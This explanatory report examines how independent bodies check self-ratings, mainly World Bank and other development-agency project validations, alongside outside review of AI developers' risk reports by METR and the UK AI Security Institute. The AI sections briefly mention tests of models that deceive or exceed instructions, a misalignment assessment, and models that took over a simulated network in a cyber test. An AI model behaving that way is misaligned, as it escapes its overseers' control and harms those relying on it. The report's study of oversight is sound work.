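# Independent review of self-rated results, in development agencies and AI companies

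## Self-ratings and the bodies that check them

Many organisations grade their own work. When a development bank's loan for a road or a training college closes, its staff write an account of the project and rate the result. A company that builds an AI model tests it for dangerous abilities and publishes a verdict on how much risk it poses. A self-rating is the grade that an agency or developer gives its own project, model or safety case. Self-ratings draw on the best information available, because the people who did the work hold the records, remember what went wrong and know which figures to trust. Those people also have the most reason to rate generously, since a poor grade reflects badly on them and may stand in the way of the next loan or product.

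A common safeguard for self-ratings is to have a separate body check them. The checkers have less to lose from a low rating, but they also know less about the work, and they depend on the organisation they are checking for most of their evidence. Development agencies have long done this. The World Bank's evaluators have collected project data for more than fifty years, according to the Independent Evaluation Group's *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan*. The practice is newer in AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists its model evaluations on its website, and the earliest entry dates from March 2023.

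### How a development project gets its grade

An evaluation unit is an office that checks or evaluates results and reports to an organisation's governing board, not to its management. At the World Bank, which lends to governments, this is the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), whose manual for reviewers (IEG 2024) describes the whole process. Each project begins with an objective, which the Bank and the borrowing government write into the loan agreement. The objective should name an outcome for people or institutions, such as better access to vocational training, not something the money buys, such as classrooms. Indicators make the objective measurable. Monitoring data consist of the indicators' starting values and the measurements that staff collect during the project.

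When the project closes, Bank staff write a completion report (formally, the Implementation Completion and Results Report) on what the project did and achieved. In it they rate the project's outcome, the quality of its monitoring and evaluation, and the Bank's performance in preparing and supervising it. The report goes to the Bank's board and becomes public at the same time.

IEG then rates the project itself on the same criteria. It calls this step a validation and says it is "not an independent evaluation of the project", since the reviewers work from the Bank's documents and an interview with the project's last manager. In a field evaluation, evaluators gather their own evidence, usually on site. IEG also adds one rating that staff do not give themselves, for the quality of the completion report. The validations feed into an annual report on the Bank's results and performance, which the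 board discusses.

The outcome rating covers how far the project achieved, or is expected to achieve, its major relevant objectives, and how efficiently it did so. Staff and validators use the same six-point scale.

| Score | Outcome rating | Shortcomings in achievement, efficiency or relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Highly satisfactory | None |
| 5 | Satisfactory | Minor |
| 4 | Moderately satisfactory | Moderate |
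| 3 | Moderately unsatisfactory | Significant |
| 2 | Unsatisfactory | Major |
| 1 | Highly unsatisfactory | Severe |

The top three grades make up the satisfactory range, so a project with moderate shortcomings counts as a success in any statistic that gives only the share of projects in that range.

Evaluators could not reliably tell a "moderate" shortcoming from a "significant" one by the words alone, so IEG derives the outcome rating from three others: the relevance of the objectives, their achievement (which evaluators call efficacy) and efficiency. It rates each as negligible, modest, substantial or high. A project needs at least "substantial" for efficacy to reach the satisfactory range, and can then still reach it with a "modest" on one of the other two. A "modest" for efficacy caps the outcome at moderately unsatisfactory, however relevant and efficient the project was.

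The scale also has a rule for objectives that change along the way. If the Bank makes a project less ambitious midway, the evaluators generally rate it against both the old and the new objectives, and weight the two results by the share of the money that the Bank paid out under each. Independent Evaluation Group reviewers learn the method from a skills project in Rwanda. The Bank had paid out 9.9% of the money under the original objectives, 70.2% after a first revision and 19.9% after a second. Against the original objectives the project earned a 3, and against each revised set a 4:

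0.099 × 3 + 0.702 × 4 + 0.199 × 4 = 3.9

That rounds to 4, moderately satisfactory. If the first revision had come after more than half of the money was disbursed, the same marks would have produced a 3. IEG wants to encourage staff to recognise trouble early and discourage them from lowering targets late to match what the project achieved.

### The evaluation units and the scale of their work

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) validated all 307 project completion reports it received in fiscal 2025, according to the *IEG Annual Report 2025*. It completed 240 validations in fiscal 2022 and 356 in fiscal 2024, and projects 315 for fiscal 2027. IEG had 119 staff in the middle of fiscal 2026, when it received 0.91% of the World Bank Group's administrative budget, and it has asked for $50.0 million for 2027. It also validates self-ratings from the International Finance Corporation,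 the Group's private-sector arm. So far it has checked a sample of about 40% of the corporation's mature investments, some 80 a year, and it expects to check all of them, about 300 a year, by fiscal 2028.

IEG used to pick some projects for a second, deeper assessment, whose ratings replaced those of the validation, according to the notes to Independent Evaluation Group's *IEG Data*. It delivered 33 of these assessments for World Bank projects in fiscal 2022 and six in fiscal 2025, and discontinued them in 2026. It has begun to replace them with "cluster evaluations", which use field case studies to examine a group of similar projects. For most individual projects, the validation rating is now final.

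The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects run by other agencies, including the World Bank and two United Nations programmes. The agency that ran the project supplies a completion report, called a terminal evaluation, and the GEF's Independent Evaluation Office validates it. The office describes validation as the final quality check on what agencies report, although its own review of the process found that validators applied good practice unevenly.

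Regional development banks have similar offices. The Asian Development Bank's Independent Evaluation Department reviews trends in the performance of the bank's lending to governments, private-sector operations, technical assistance and country programmes each year, most recently in the *2026 Annual Evaluation Review* (2026). The Islamic Development Bank's evaluation department marked its thirty-fifth year in the bank's *2025 Annual Evaluation Report* (2026). Heads of evaluation from the multilateral banks also meet in an Evaluation Cooperation Group, which has published common evaluation standards since 2012, so grades from different banks are at least roughly comparable.

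### How an AI model gets its verdict

AI has no equally settled arrangement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that what the public knows about AI and its risks has come mainly from the companies themselves. Still, the larger developers follow a recognisable sequence.

An AI developer's self-rating starts with internal evaluations. Its staff set the model tasks in areas such as hacking or biology, score the answers, and examine how the model behaves when it has a chance to deceive or to exceed its instructions. These scores serve the same purpose as monitoring data in a development project, and they have their own weaknesses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has warned that results can shift with something as small as the order of the answer options. "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it," the company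 wrote in a post that Ryan summarises in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

When the company releases the model, it publishes a system card, which sets out the test results and safeguards for that release. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its AI models pose. Its scope is wider than a system card's, since it can cover several models at once, including unreleased ones. Anthropic has committed to one every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such a report should contain threat models (descriptions of how harm could come about), evidence, mitigations, an analysis of the risk and a look back at past decisions.

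Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend. The section rests on eight numbered claims, each with supporting arguments. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong covert capabilities, rates the expected harm from known misalignment as low, and holds that severe and pervasive misalignment it has failed to notice is "very unlikely". The section then gives an overall assessment of risk, which is the closest thing in the AI industry to a self-rating of outcome. Anthropic chooses the claims and the words for the grades, while World Bank staff and their validators share a scale and a method.

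The last step, when it happens, is a review by an outsider. Two reviews of the August document show how much this step can vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the text. This is a document review, in which an outsider checks a developer's report and its supporting evidence without running new tests, and it is the closest equivalent to a World Bank validation. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company also supplied extensive non-public data. The reviewers agreed with the company's overall verdict but not with every part of it.

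Anthropic's policy commits the company only to "work towards a practice of" public external review, as quoted by thezvi, and the company publishes some verdicts without such review. When it judged the chemical and biological risk of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, it disclosed no outside assessment of its non-public evidence, according to the forum post *Review of the CB risk determination*. IEG, by contrast, reviews every completion report that the World Bank sends it. *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports that an instance of Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos 5 checked the August misalignment section against internal documents in twenty-four minutes. Because Anthropic used its own model, this check is part of the self-rating rather than an external review.

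METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) supplied the reviewers in both August cases. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, and Business Standard puts its staff at around 35. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. Of the fifteen model evaluations it lists, it carried out twelve in partnership with the developer.

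The UK AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation inside the British government's science and technology department, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release, but it has no legal power to make companies hand them over, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Its independent tests measure the model directly instead of checking the developer's account. In one test, covered in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models running without their usual safeguards took over a simulated company network in every completed run.

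### A finished project and a forecast

A completion report mostly covers what has already happened. Staff write it after the loan has closed, and a validator can compare the result with the objective already set out in a legal agreement. Evaluators judge the results as they stand on the date of the evaluation. In an example from the Independent Evaluation Group, if a flood has wiped out everything a project achieved by then, the project does not get a favourable rating for efficacy, although the Bank may still get one for its own performance.

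Project reviews include some forecasting. The definition of outcome includes results that staff expect but do not yet have, and every validation discusses the risk that results will not last. That discussion is the part of a review that most resembles a safety claim, but IEG does not rate the risk.

A risk report consists largely of forecasts. Rating severe misalignment "very unlikely" is a claim about what models will do in future, in uses the developer may not have foreseen. Later events will rarely settle whether the rating was right, since a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the risk was one in ten thousand or one in twenty. By contrast, a count of trained workers in Rwanda is much better evidence of whether a project that promised to train them succeeded.

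The standard can also change. The August *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for two of the dangers Anthropic tracks, automated AI research and novel biological or chemical weapons. There may be good reasons for both changes. But when the World Bank makes a project's objective less ambitious, the original objective normally still counts towards the grade, whereas Anthropic, as thezvi observes, can rewrite its policy whenever it likes.

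Because the system is in use, the facts behind a rating can change, or turn out to have been wrong, while the rating stays the same. Anthropic runs filters that block conversations about biological weapons. After its February 2026 risk report, it discovered that an internal setting had switched off the filters and the record of their alerts on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. The gap lasted eleven months and covered about 133 million exchanges. The company searched these and found no clearly malicious use. Clubic reports that it still moved its rating of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", because it now thought other undiscovered faults of the same kind were more likely. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the change as a downgrade of the company's own February verdict.

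An outside review also goes out of date. The review METR published on 5 November 2026 assesses the models Anthropic had on 15 July. By November, METR had already published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

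## What a desk validation does and what it leaves out

For most World Bank projects, the independent check on a self-rating relies on four documents and one conversation. The Independent Evaluation Group lists the documents in its manual and does not expect reviewers to look for evidence elsewhere. In practice, this is what the group means by a validation rather than an evaluation. Only the completion report covers what the project achieved. The other three documents mostly record what the Bank and the borrowing government intended.

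### From completion report to published review

When a completion report reaches IEG, a coordinator assigns it to a reviewer, who collects the other documents. The financing agreement, the legal contract with the borrower, contains the objective. The project appraisal document, which Bank staff write before the board approves the money, gives the planned costs, activities and indicators. The reviewer uses the country partnership framework, the Bank's strategy for the country, to judge whether the objective was relevant. If the Bank restructured the project along the way, the reviewer also gets the amended agreement and the paper that explains the change.

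The reviewer takes the wording of the objective from the contract, because the completion report's version is itself under review. Many objectives combine several outcomes with a list of activities. One farming project in Kyrgyzstan aimed to improve the incentives, productivity, profitability and sustainability of the country's agriculture through land reform, advice to new private farms, a market information system and other activities. IEG uses this example to teach reviewers to rate the four outcomes. The market information system is only a step towards them, so setting one up is not enough to earn the project a good rating.

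Before finishing the draft, the reviewer interviews the project's last manager, who can add information and answer questions about the report. The reviewer does not show the manager the draft or the proposed ratings. If the manager does not reply within ten working days, the reviewer continues without the interview. The procedure does not include interviews with the borrowing government or the project's intended beneficiaries, although some completion reports include the borrower's own assessment or a beneficiary survey in an appendix.

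A senior evaluator from IEG's review panel then reads the same documents and the draft. This second reader checks that the reviewer identified the objectives correctly, applied the rules and was critical enough of the data. The two can discuss the draft several times, and the coordinator steps in if they cannot agree. The coordinator or an IEG manager then checks the draft. These checks guard against a careless or lenient reviewer, but rereading the same documents cannot reveal facts that are missing from them.

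The draft then goes to the Bank's director for the region, who forwards it to the staff who know the project best and normally has ten working days to reply. The director may also invite the borrower to comment. IEG does not expect to change anything if the reply only repeats the completion report, but new facts or a compelling new argument can change the ratings. The reviewer marks any new facts in the text as coming from the region. A director who is unhappy with the draft can ask for a meeting, which IEG attends mainly to listen.

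The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) then publishes the review, which lists the Bank's ratings beside IEG's and briefly explains each difference. IEG allows itself 180 days after receiving the completion report, according to the product descriptions in its work programme.

Bank staff therefore have two chances to supply more evidence after they submit their report. This is reasonable because they know the project, and a reviewer who has only read about it will make mistakes. But staff have more reason to send evidence that raises a rating than evidence that lowers it. Nobody outside the Bank has an equal right of reply, and even the borrower comments only if the director asks.

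IEG and the Bank have designed a new format for the completion report and the review, which they planned to launch in 2026. It puts both documents in one computer system, so reviewers can comment directly on the Bank's text. IEG has also started to pilot AI tools in validations. Both changes should save time, but neither adds a new source of evidence about the project.

### How three ratings become one

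The reviewer rates relevance, the first of the three ratings behind the outcome, by comparing the objective with the country strategy in force when the project closes. Full alignment is rated "high" and partial alignment "modest". The Bank helps write both the strategy and the objective, so a mismatch is most likely when a country's circumstances changed and the project did not. The Independent Evaluation Group also lets reviewers lower the relevance rating if the objective is vague, or if it promises only things that money can buy when the project could have aimed for more.

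Assessing efficacy takes the most work. For each objective, reviewers consider how far the project achieved it and whether the project caused the result. Farmers' incomes, for example, may have risen because of good rain, better export prices or another donor's programme. The Bank rarely runs randomised experiments that would settle this, so reviewers look for weaker evidence in the completion report, such as a timeline of events, the trend before and after the project, or a comparison with areas the project did not reach. They only need to find it plausible that the project made the difference.

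Under this test, a reviewer may rate efficacy "modest" or even "negligible" if a project met its target mainly because of outside events. A rating of "substantial" or "high" can be correct if conditions worsened but would have worsened more without the project. Bank staff have the burden of proof in both cases, and a reviewer can mark a project down for insufficient evidence as well as for poor results.

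When a project has several objectives, the reviewer weights them equally, regardless of how much was spent on each, unless the loan agreement or the appraisal document gives them different weights. If half the objectives are rated "substantial" or higher and half are rated lower, the reviewer rounds up or down depending on how strong the better ratings are, then checks the result against an overall judgement of what the project achieved.

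For projects in countries affected by fragility or conflict, Bank staff may count stronger public institutions as an additional objective, even if it isn't in the loan agreement. Suppose a project promised better services and better job prospects for young people, and delivered only the services. One success out of two leaves efficacy on the borderline. If the project also strengthened the local authorities, staff can claim two out of three, which points towards "substantial". The rating then no longer measures only what the Bank promised, though working institutions may be the most valuable result of such a project.

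To judge efficiency, the reviewer compares the project's costs with its benefits and with what is normal in the sector. If Bank staff calculated an economic rate of return before approval, they should normally calculate it again at the end. The reviewer records how much of the project's cost the calculation covers, because a high return on a tenth of the spending is little evidence about the rest. Delays and poor administration also count against efficiency.

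The three ratings combine like this:

| Outcome rating | Relevance, efficacy and efficiency |
|---|---|
| Highly satisfactory (6) | Efficacy high, one of the other two high, and the third at least substantial |
| Satisfactory (5) | All three at least substantial, but not enough highs for a 6 |
| Moderately satisfactory (4) | Efficacy at least substantial, one of the other two modest, and the third at least substantial |
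| Moderately unsatisfactory (3) | Efficacy modest and at least one of the others substantial or better, with none negligible; or efficacy at least substantial and both others modest |
| Unsatisfactory (2) | All three modest, or exactly one negligible |
| Highly unsatisfactory (1) | Two or three negligible |

Sixteen of the 64 possible combinations produce an outcome in the satisfactory range. Efficacy counts most, but the other two ratings can still matter a lot, as the skills project in Rwanda shows. Against its final, easier objectives, the project received a "high" for efficacy but only a "modest" for efficiency, so its outcome was a 4. A "substantial" for efficiency would have made it a 5.

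These are rules of thumb, and reviewers have some discretion. If efficacy is "substantial" overall but one objective was rated only "modest", they can give a 5 or a 4. IEG prints the rules both as a list and as a tree of cases, and the two versions differ in one place. A project with "modest" relevance, "modest" efficacy and "negligible" efficiency gets a 2 under the list and a 1 under the tree. Both ratings are below the satisfactory range, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the share of projects in that range.

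Some failed projects never receive an outcome rating. If the Bank cancels a project before paying out 5% of the money or $1 million, whichever is smaller, staff write a short note instead of a completion report. IEG then rates the relevance of the objective, the Bank's preparation and the quality of the note. The outcome statistics therefore leave out these projects, even those the Bank spent years preparing.

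### When the targets change

"Split rating" is IEG's term for a grade that combines results against a project's old and new objectives. The reviewer judges the whole life of the project against each set of objectives, not just the period in which that set applied. Relevance and efficiency get one rating each, so only efficacy can make the two outcome ratings differ.

Suppose a project earns a 3 (moderately unsatisfactory) against its original targets and a 5 (satisfactory) against easier ones that the Bank approved later. At the time of the change, the Bank had paid out 60% of the money:

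0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8

IEG rounds to the nearest whole number, so the project gets a 4, moderately satisfactory. If the change had come when 20% of the money had been paid out, the average would be 4.6 and the rating a 5. At 80%, the average would be 3.4 and the rating a 3. With these two marks, the project stays in the satisfactory range unless more than three quarters of the money was paid out before the change.

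A project can therefore fall well short of its original targets, spend most of its money before anyone revises them, and still count as a success in the Bank's statistics. The published review contains both marks, but a reader who sees only the final 4 cannot tell this project from one that kept its targets and had moderate shortcomings. The weights also depend on money, not time, so a project that spent very little in its first four years would lose very little by lowering its targets in the fifth.

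Reviewers do not apply a split rating every time a project's objectives are revised. If the project became more ambitious, they generally judge it against the new objectives alone. They may do the same if the ambition stayed the same, for instance because work moved to a similar region, but Bank staff then have to show that the new task was as hard as the old one. If the project became less ambitious, staff can still argue that a split rating makes no sense in that particular case.

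Indicators are easier to change. Dropping or rewording one does not necessarily trigger a split rating, because the new indicator may be a better measure of the same outcome, and IEG encourages staff to make such improvements. But a team could swap a demanding indicator for an easy one and present the change as an improvement. The reviewer has to spot this by comparing the original appraisal document with the completion report, and has to defend the judgement in the review.

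### The Global Environment Facility's division of labour

The GEF has been more selective than the World Bank. In 2020 its Independent Evaluation Office validated all the reports from nine agencies, but checked only a sample for quality and consistency from the World Bank, the United Nations Development Programme and the United Nations Environment Programme (*Report on the Review of the GEF Terminal Evaluation Validation Process*, 2020). Those three agencies had run GEF projects the longest, and their reports had improved enough for the office to rely on them. The office's own validations supplied only about 24% of the data for that year's performance report.

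In most cases the GEF's check followed one by the agency. It drew on a similar set of documents: the completion report, the approval document, the agency's validation if there was one, the mid-term review, and the regular progress reports. The review looked at twelve of these validations and found that the number and quality of the supporting documents varied widely. Twelve is a small sample, but some weaknesses are inherent in these kinds of documents. Project managers write the progress reports, and the mid-term review is usually two or three years older than the completion report, so neither is a good way to find out whether a manager's final account is too favorable.

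Reports from the development banks often lacked some of the ratings the GEF wanted, such as those for the design of the monitoring or the quality of execution. The validators supplied the missing ratings, which is not really validation because there was no self-rating to check. For those criteria, the rating in the GEF's statistics was the first anyone had given, and it came from someone who had read about the project.

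Feedback was another weak point. At the World Bank, staff see IEG's draft and can dispute it. But most of the agencies whose reports the GEF had validated did not know that it had done so or had published the results, so they were unlikely to use the corrections to write better reports the next time.

The GEF Independent Evaluation Office's review suggested that the GEF could free up staff by validating only a sample of reports from three more agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization, the International Fund for Agricultural Development and the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. All three have independent evaluation offices that write the reports or check their quality, and 96% of their reports were rated moderately satisfactory or better for quality. Sampling would be enough to show whether an agency's ratings are reliable on average, but most of its individual ratings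 would not get a second check from the GEF.

### What an audit or a visit would add

A desk reviewer is well placed to spot inconsistencies in a completion report. Component costs should add up to the project's cost, and the objective should match the contract. IEG also gives reviewers a list of suspicious patterns. If efficacy is only "modest" but efficiency is "substantial", something is probably wrong, since a project that achieved little has few benefits to justify its costs. A good outcome despite poor Bank performance also needs explaining.

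A false report is much harder to catch when it is consistent. The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) acknowledges that the reliability of its ratings "depends critically on the accuracy and quality of the evidence" in the completion report, so it also rates the quality of the report. Reviewers look for credible sources, several kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion, and candour about what went wrong. In IEG's experience, some of the best reports come from projects that failed. But reviewers cannot tell that a report omits a problem unless something else in the documents reveals it.

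IEG's example of an unintended effect is a road that was built efficiently and in line with the project's objective, after which people cleared the surrounding forest. IEG holds that such a project could not receive a favourable outcome rating if the damage was significant and the project caused it. A desk reviewer will learn about the clearing if the Bank's staff mention it, but otherwise the rating will probably stand.

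A validator could check some of a project's results without visiting the site. The Independent Evaluation Group uses satellite images in its larger evaluations to measure forest cover, detect floods and estimate from lights at night whether electricity has reached an area. When it validates the self-ratings of the International Finance Corporation, it consults external or independent sources as well as the project's own papers, and it can visit a few of the clients. The narrow evidence behind a World Bank validation therefore reflects a choice about how much work to do on each project, not a limit of desk work.

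External auditors examine a project's accounts and qualify their opinion if they find something wrong. The validator does not repeat this work, but reads the completion report to see whether the audits arrived on time, whether the auditors qualified their opinion and why, and whether the Bank could account for all its money. If the report doesn't discuss qualifications, the validator notes the gap. Proven corruption should rule out a favourable outcome rating, because it means the project used its resources inefficiently. A clean audit is not evidence of success, since a training college can account for every dollar and still produce graduates whom nobody wants to hire.

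| Check | Main evidence | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | The agency's report, the project's founding documents and an interview | Ratings that break the rules, weak arguments, contradictions, targets lowered midway | False or selective data, harm that the report omits |
| Financial audit | Accounts and payment records | Missing money, poor controls, misstated accounts | Spending that was honest but achieved nothing |
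| Field evaluation | Site visits, interviews and data that the evaluators gather themselves | Results that do not exist or did not last, outside causes, effects the agency did not report | Changes that nobody measured at the start |

Of the three, only a field evaluation sends someone to see whether the college has students. The evaluators must also investigate for themselves whether the results had other causes, such as economic trends or the work of other donors, while a desk reviewer depends on what Bank staff wrote about those causes. This is a good reason for IEG's rule that a field rating replaces the desk rating. However, if nobody recorded what workers earned before a training programme, evaluators who arrive years later can ask people to remember but cannot measure it.

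Very few projects ever got such a visit, and the number fell steeply. The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) completed around 60 field assessments in fiscal 2017. IEG's manual for reviewers, last revised in May 2024, still gives the share of World Bank projects that receive one as 20 to 25%, but the figures in IEG's work programme are much lower. The number of field assessments was 14% of the number of validations in fiscal 2022, 3% in fiscal 2023 and about 2% in fiscal 2025, the last full year before IEG discontinued field assessments.

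Cost is probably part of the explanation. IEG spent about 19% of its $43.9 million on validations in fiscal 2025 and completed nearly 480 of them across the World Bank Group, at roughly $17,000 each. It would be hard to send evaluators abroad to collect new data for that amount.

The field assessments that IEG did carry out are also a poor guide to how often desk validators are wrong. Reviewers could recommend a project for a visit if they had a major disagreement with the Bank's report, if the project was innovative or had serious environmental or social problems, if IEG had seldom evaluated that country, or if a board member had asked. These are sensible reasons for a visit, but the few projects chosen this way are not a random sample, so even a large difference between their field and desk ratings would not show the error rate for the other 98%.

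The cluster evaluations that replace them have a different purpose. IEG planned two for fiscal 2026, one on loans that governments can draw on after a disaster and one on the International Finance Corporation's climate investments. The second combines six field assessments, from Argentina, Brazil, China, Poland, Romania and the United Kingdom, to find out what made the investments work. IEG also expects 20 to 30 in-depth studies a year for the corporation as part of a reform now under way, some of them with visits to clients. Its plans include no similar programme of individual field checks for loans to governments, which make up most of the projects it validates.

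## The gap between self-ratings and validated ratings

The rating gap is the difference between self-ratings and validated ratings across a group of projects. Development banks call it the disconnect. Evaluators often take a wide gap as a sign that staff lack candour. A narrow gap is harder to interpret, because a desk reviewer who relies on the staff's report may find nothing in it to disagree with.

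### How to compute the gap

The simplest way to measure the gap is to take the share of projects that staff rate in the satisfactory range and subtract the share that validators rate there. Suppose staff rate 90 of 100 projects in the satisfactory range. Validators lower ten of them from moderately satisfactory to moderately unsatisfactory and raise three others into the satisfactory range. The validated share is then 83%, so the gap is 7 percentage points.

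Another method is to count the projects that validators downgrade. Suppose that validators also lower 15 projects in the same group from satisfactory to moderately satisfactory. They have now downgraded 25% of the projects, but the difference in shares is still 7 points, because those 15 projects stay within the satisfactory range and the three upgrades cancel out three of the other downgrades.

Some evaluators instead average the differences on the rating scale. Here validators lowered 25 ratings and raised three, each by one step, so the average difference is −22/100, or −0.22 points. Seven points, 25% and −0.22 all describe the same hundred projects, so a reader needs to know which method each lender used to compare their gaps.

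### The published figures

The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) is a United Nations agency that finances farming and rural projects. The *2026 Annual Report on the Independent Evaluation of IFAD* compares the ratings that staff and IFAD's Independent Office of Evaluation gave to projects completed between 2015 and 2024. The evaluators gave lower ratings than staff on every criterion, and the differences were statistically significant. For effectiveness and efficiency, the gap widened up to the projects completed in 2018–2020, then narrowed to its smallest of the decade. For innovation and for environmental and climate work, the gap has widened since 2019–2021.

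Many GEF projects have outcome ratings from progress reports, a completion report and a validation. The GEF's evaluation office compared all three for 596 projects in its *Annual Performance Report 2020* (2020). Progress reports rated 96% of the projects in the satisfactory range, completion reports 92% and validations 84%. From these percentages, the gap between completion reports and validations is 8 percentage points, although the office gives it as 6.

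The African Development Bank's figures are older but more detailed. The *Evaluation of the AfDB's Self-Evaluation Systems and Processes* (2020), by the bank's Independent Development Evaluation unit (IDEV), uses ratings for 137 public-sector projects that closed in 2016 and 2017. The bank rated projects from 1 to 4 on relevance, effectiveness, efficiency and sustainability, and counted an average of 2.5 or higher as satisfactory. By that rule, staff rated 97% of the projects satisfactory and validators about 82%. With a threshold of 3, the grade the bank calls "satisfactory", the shares fall to 80% for staff and about 41% for validators.

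| Lender | Projects | What the gap compares | Gap (validators lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Fund for Agricultural Development | 261, completed 2015–2024 | Average rating on a six-point scale | 0.14 points (innovation) to 0.44 points (relevance) |
| Global Environment Facility | 596, analysed in 2020 | Share in the satisfactory range | 8 percentage points |
| African Development Bank | 137, closed 2016–2017 | Share with an average of at least 2.5 out of 4 | 15 percentage points |
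| African Development Bank | The same 137 | Share with an average of at least 3 out of 4 | 39 percentage points |

The gap at the African Development Bank more than doubles with the higher bar because validators gave 41% of the projects an average between 2.5 and 2.9, while staff gave only 18% an average in that range. Averaging the ratings also made it easier for weak projects to clear the lower bar. A project with a 4 for relevance, a 3 each for efficiency and sustainability, and a 1 for effectiveness would average 2.75 and count as satisfactory, despite having achieved very little. High marks for relevance were common because staff could usually argue that a project fitted the strategies of the bank and the borrower.

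By mid-2024, the African Development Bank had switched to a decision tree that gives effectiveness more weight, so a gap computed today would not be comparable with the 15-point gap of 2016–2017. The change is described in *Comparative Analysis of Project Development Effectiveness Management Tools for Sovereign Guaranteed Operations*, in which the Inter-American Development Bank's evaluation office compared the rules of five lenders.

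The table omits the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, although both validate every completion report. The World Bank's IEG shows its own outcome ratings by default on its public dashboard, *World Bank Project Ratings*. Readers can still calculate the gap for any group of projects by going through the published reviews, which give both self-ratings and validated ratings.

Self-ratings can still be informative when they are too high. In its comments on the *2025 Report on IFAD's Development Effectiveness* (2025), IFAD's evaluation office noted that staff and independent ratings correlate positively on every criterion. But readers can't correct staff ratings by subtracting a fixed amount, because the gap varies by region and criterion. It was smallest in Asia and the Pacific on most criteria, and largest in Latin America and in West and Central Africa on several.

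### What a small gap can mean

Suppose staff rate 100 projects satisfactory, but 20 of them failed. The completion reports on eight of the failed projects contain enough information for a careful reader to recognise the failure, so a desk reviewer downgrades those eight. The gap between self-ratings and validated ratings is then 8 percentage points, and the reviewer has endorsed the other 12 failed projects as satisfactory.

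Now suppose that staff write less candidly, and only two of the 20 reports contain the information. The reviewer works just as carefully but downgrades only two projects. The gap falls to 2 points while the number of endorsed failures rises to 18. Anyone tracking only the gap would think that self-rating had improved.

Real improvement could produce the same gap. Suppose staff admit 15 of the 20 failures themselves, which leaves five among the 85 projects they rate satisfactory. If the reports on two of those five contain enough information to show the failure, the reviewer again downgrades two projects and the gap is again 2 points. This time, the reviewer has accepted only three failed projects as satisfactory.

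| Situation | Failures staff admit | Failures the reviewer finds | Failures the reviewer endorses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 0 | 8 | 12 | 8 points |
| Less candid reports | 0 | 2 | 18 | 2 points |
| More honest self-ratings | 15 | 2 | 3 | 2 points |

Readers cannot distinguish less candid reports from more honest ratings using the gap alone, because it does not show how many projects really failed.

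A wide gap can mislead too, because reviewers also downgrade projects for poor documentation. *Behind the Mirror* (2016), IEG's study of the World Bank Group's self-evaluation systems, found that inadequate evidence was a factor in 70% of downgrades, and some of those projects may have succeeded. If the reviewer in the original example also downgraded four successful projects for lack of evidence, the gap would rise from 8 to 12 points, but the reviewer would still have endorsed 12 failures.

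The African Development Bank's figures show how hard it is to interpret a change in the gap. The gap fell from 20 points for projects that closed in 2016 to 12 points for those that closed in 2017. Staff rated nearly the same share satisfactory in both years, 98% and then 97%. The gap narrowed because the share that validators rated satisfactory rose from 78% to 85%. With a threshold of 3, staff became more generous, and their share rose from 76% to 82%, but the validated share rose faster, from 31% to 47%.

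More modest self-ratings therefore cannot explain much of the fall. The projects may have been better, or the reports better documented, and AfDB's IDEV did rate the monitoring of the later projects higher. But the figures would look the same if staff had left out more bad news or the validators had become more lenient.

The GEF's Independent Evaluation Office looked at 50 projects with unsatisfactory outcomes and found that the progress reports for the vast majority had mentioned the problems that later caused them to fail. This suggests that staff may describe trouble in the text even when they rate generously. But the finding doesn't show how often reports on failed projects reveal the failure, because the sample included only projects rated unsatisfactory. If staff concealed a failure and the validator endorsed their rating, the project would have been rated satisfactory and left out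 of the sample.

A better test would be to send evaluators to a random sample of projects that desk reviewers had already rated, and compare the two sets of ratings. The World Bank's old field assessments are a poor substitute because their projects were not chosen at random. A researcher would also have to recover the projects' desk ratings from the original reviews, since the World Bank's IEG data set includes only the field ratings for them.

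Of the 261 projects in IFAD's 2026 report, 212 had only a validation, 46 had a fuller performance evaluation, and three had an impact evaluation. If the gap was much wider for the 49 projects with a fuller evaluation, this would suggest that desk reviewers miss a good deal. The comparison would have to allow for how the office chose those projects.

### Why staff rate generously

IEG's *Behind the Mirror* examines incentives at the World Bank Group. It draws on interviews with 110 managers and staff and 14 people in partner agencies, as well as focus groups, game-based workshops, and project data. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out how staff see the system, but they cannot show how much any one incentive raises the ratings.

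Most World Bank staff did not think self-evaluation produced timely and credible information. They wrote the reports because they had to, so the reports were less candid and less carefully analysed. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) concluded that this happened because managers paid too much attention to ratings and cared more about the volume of lending than about results, and because few people valued the knowledge in the reports. Managers also put pressure on teams over the gap between self-ratings and validated ratings. IEG wanted managers to reward staff for good monitoring and for finding and fixing problems instead.

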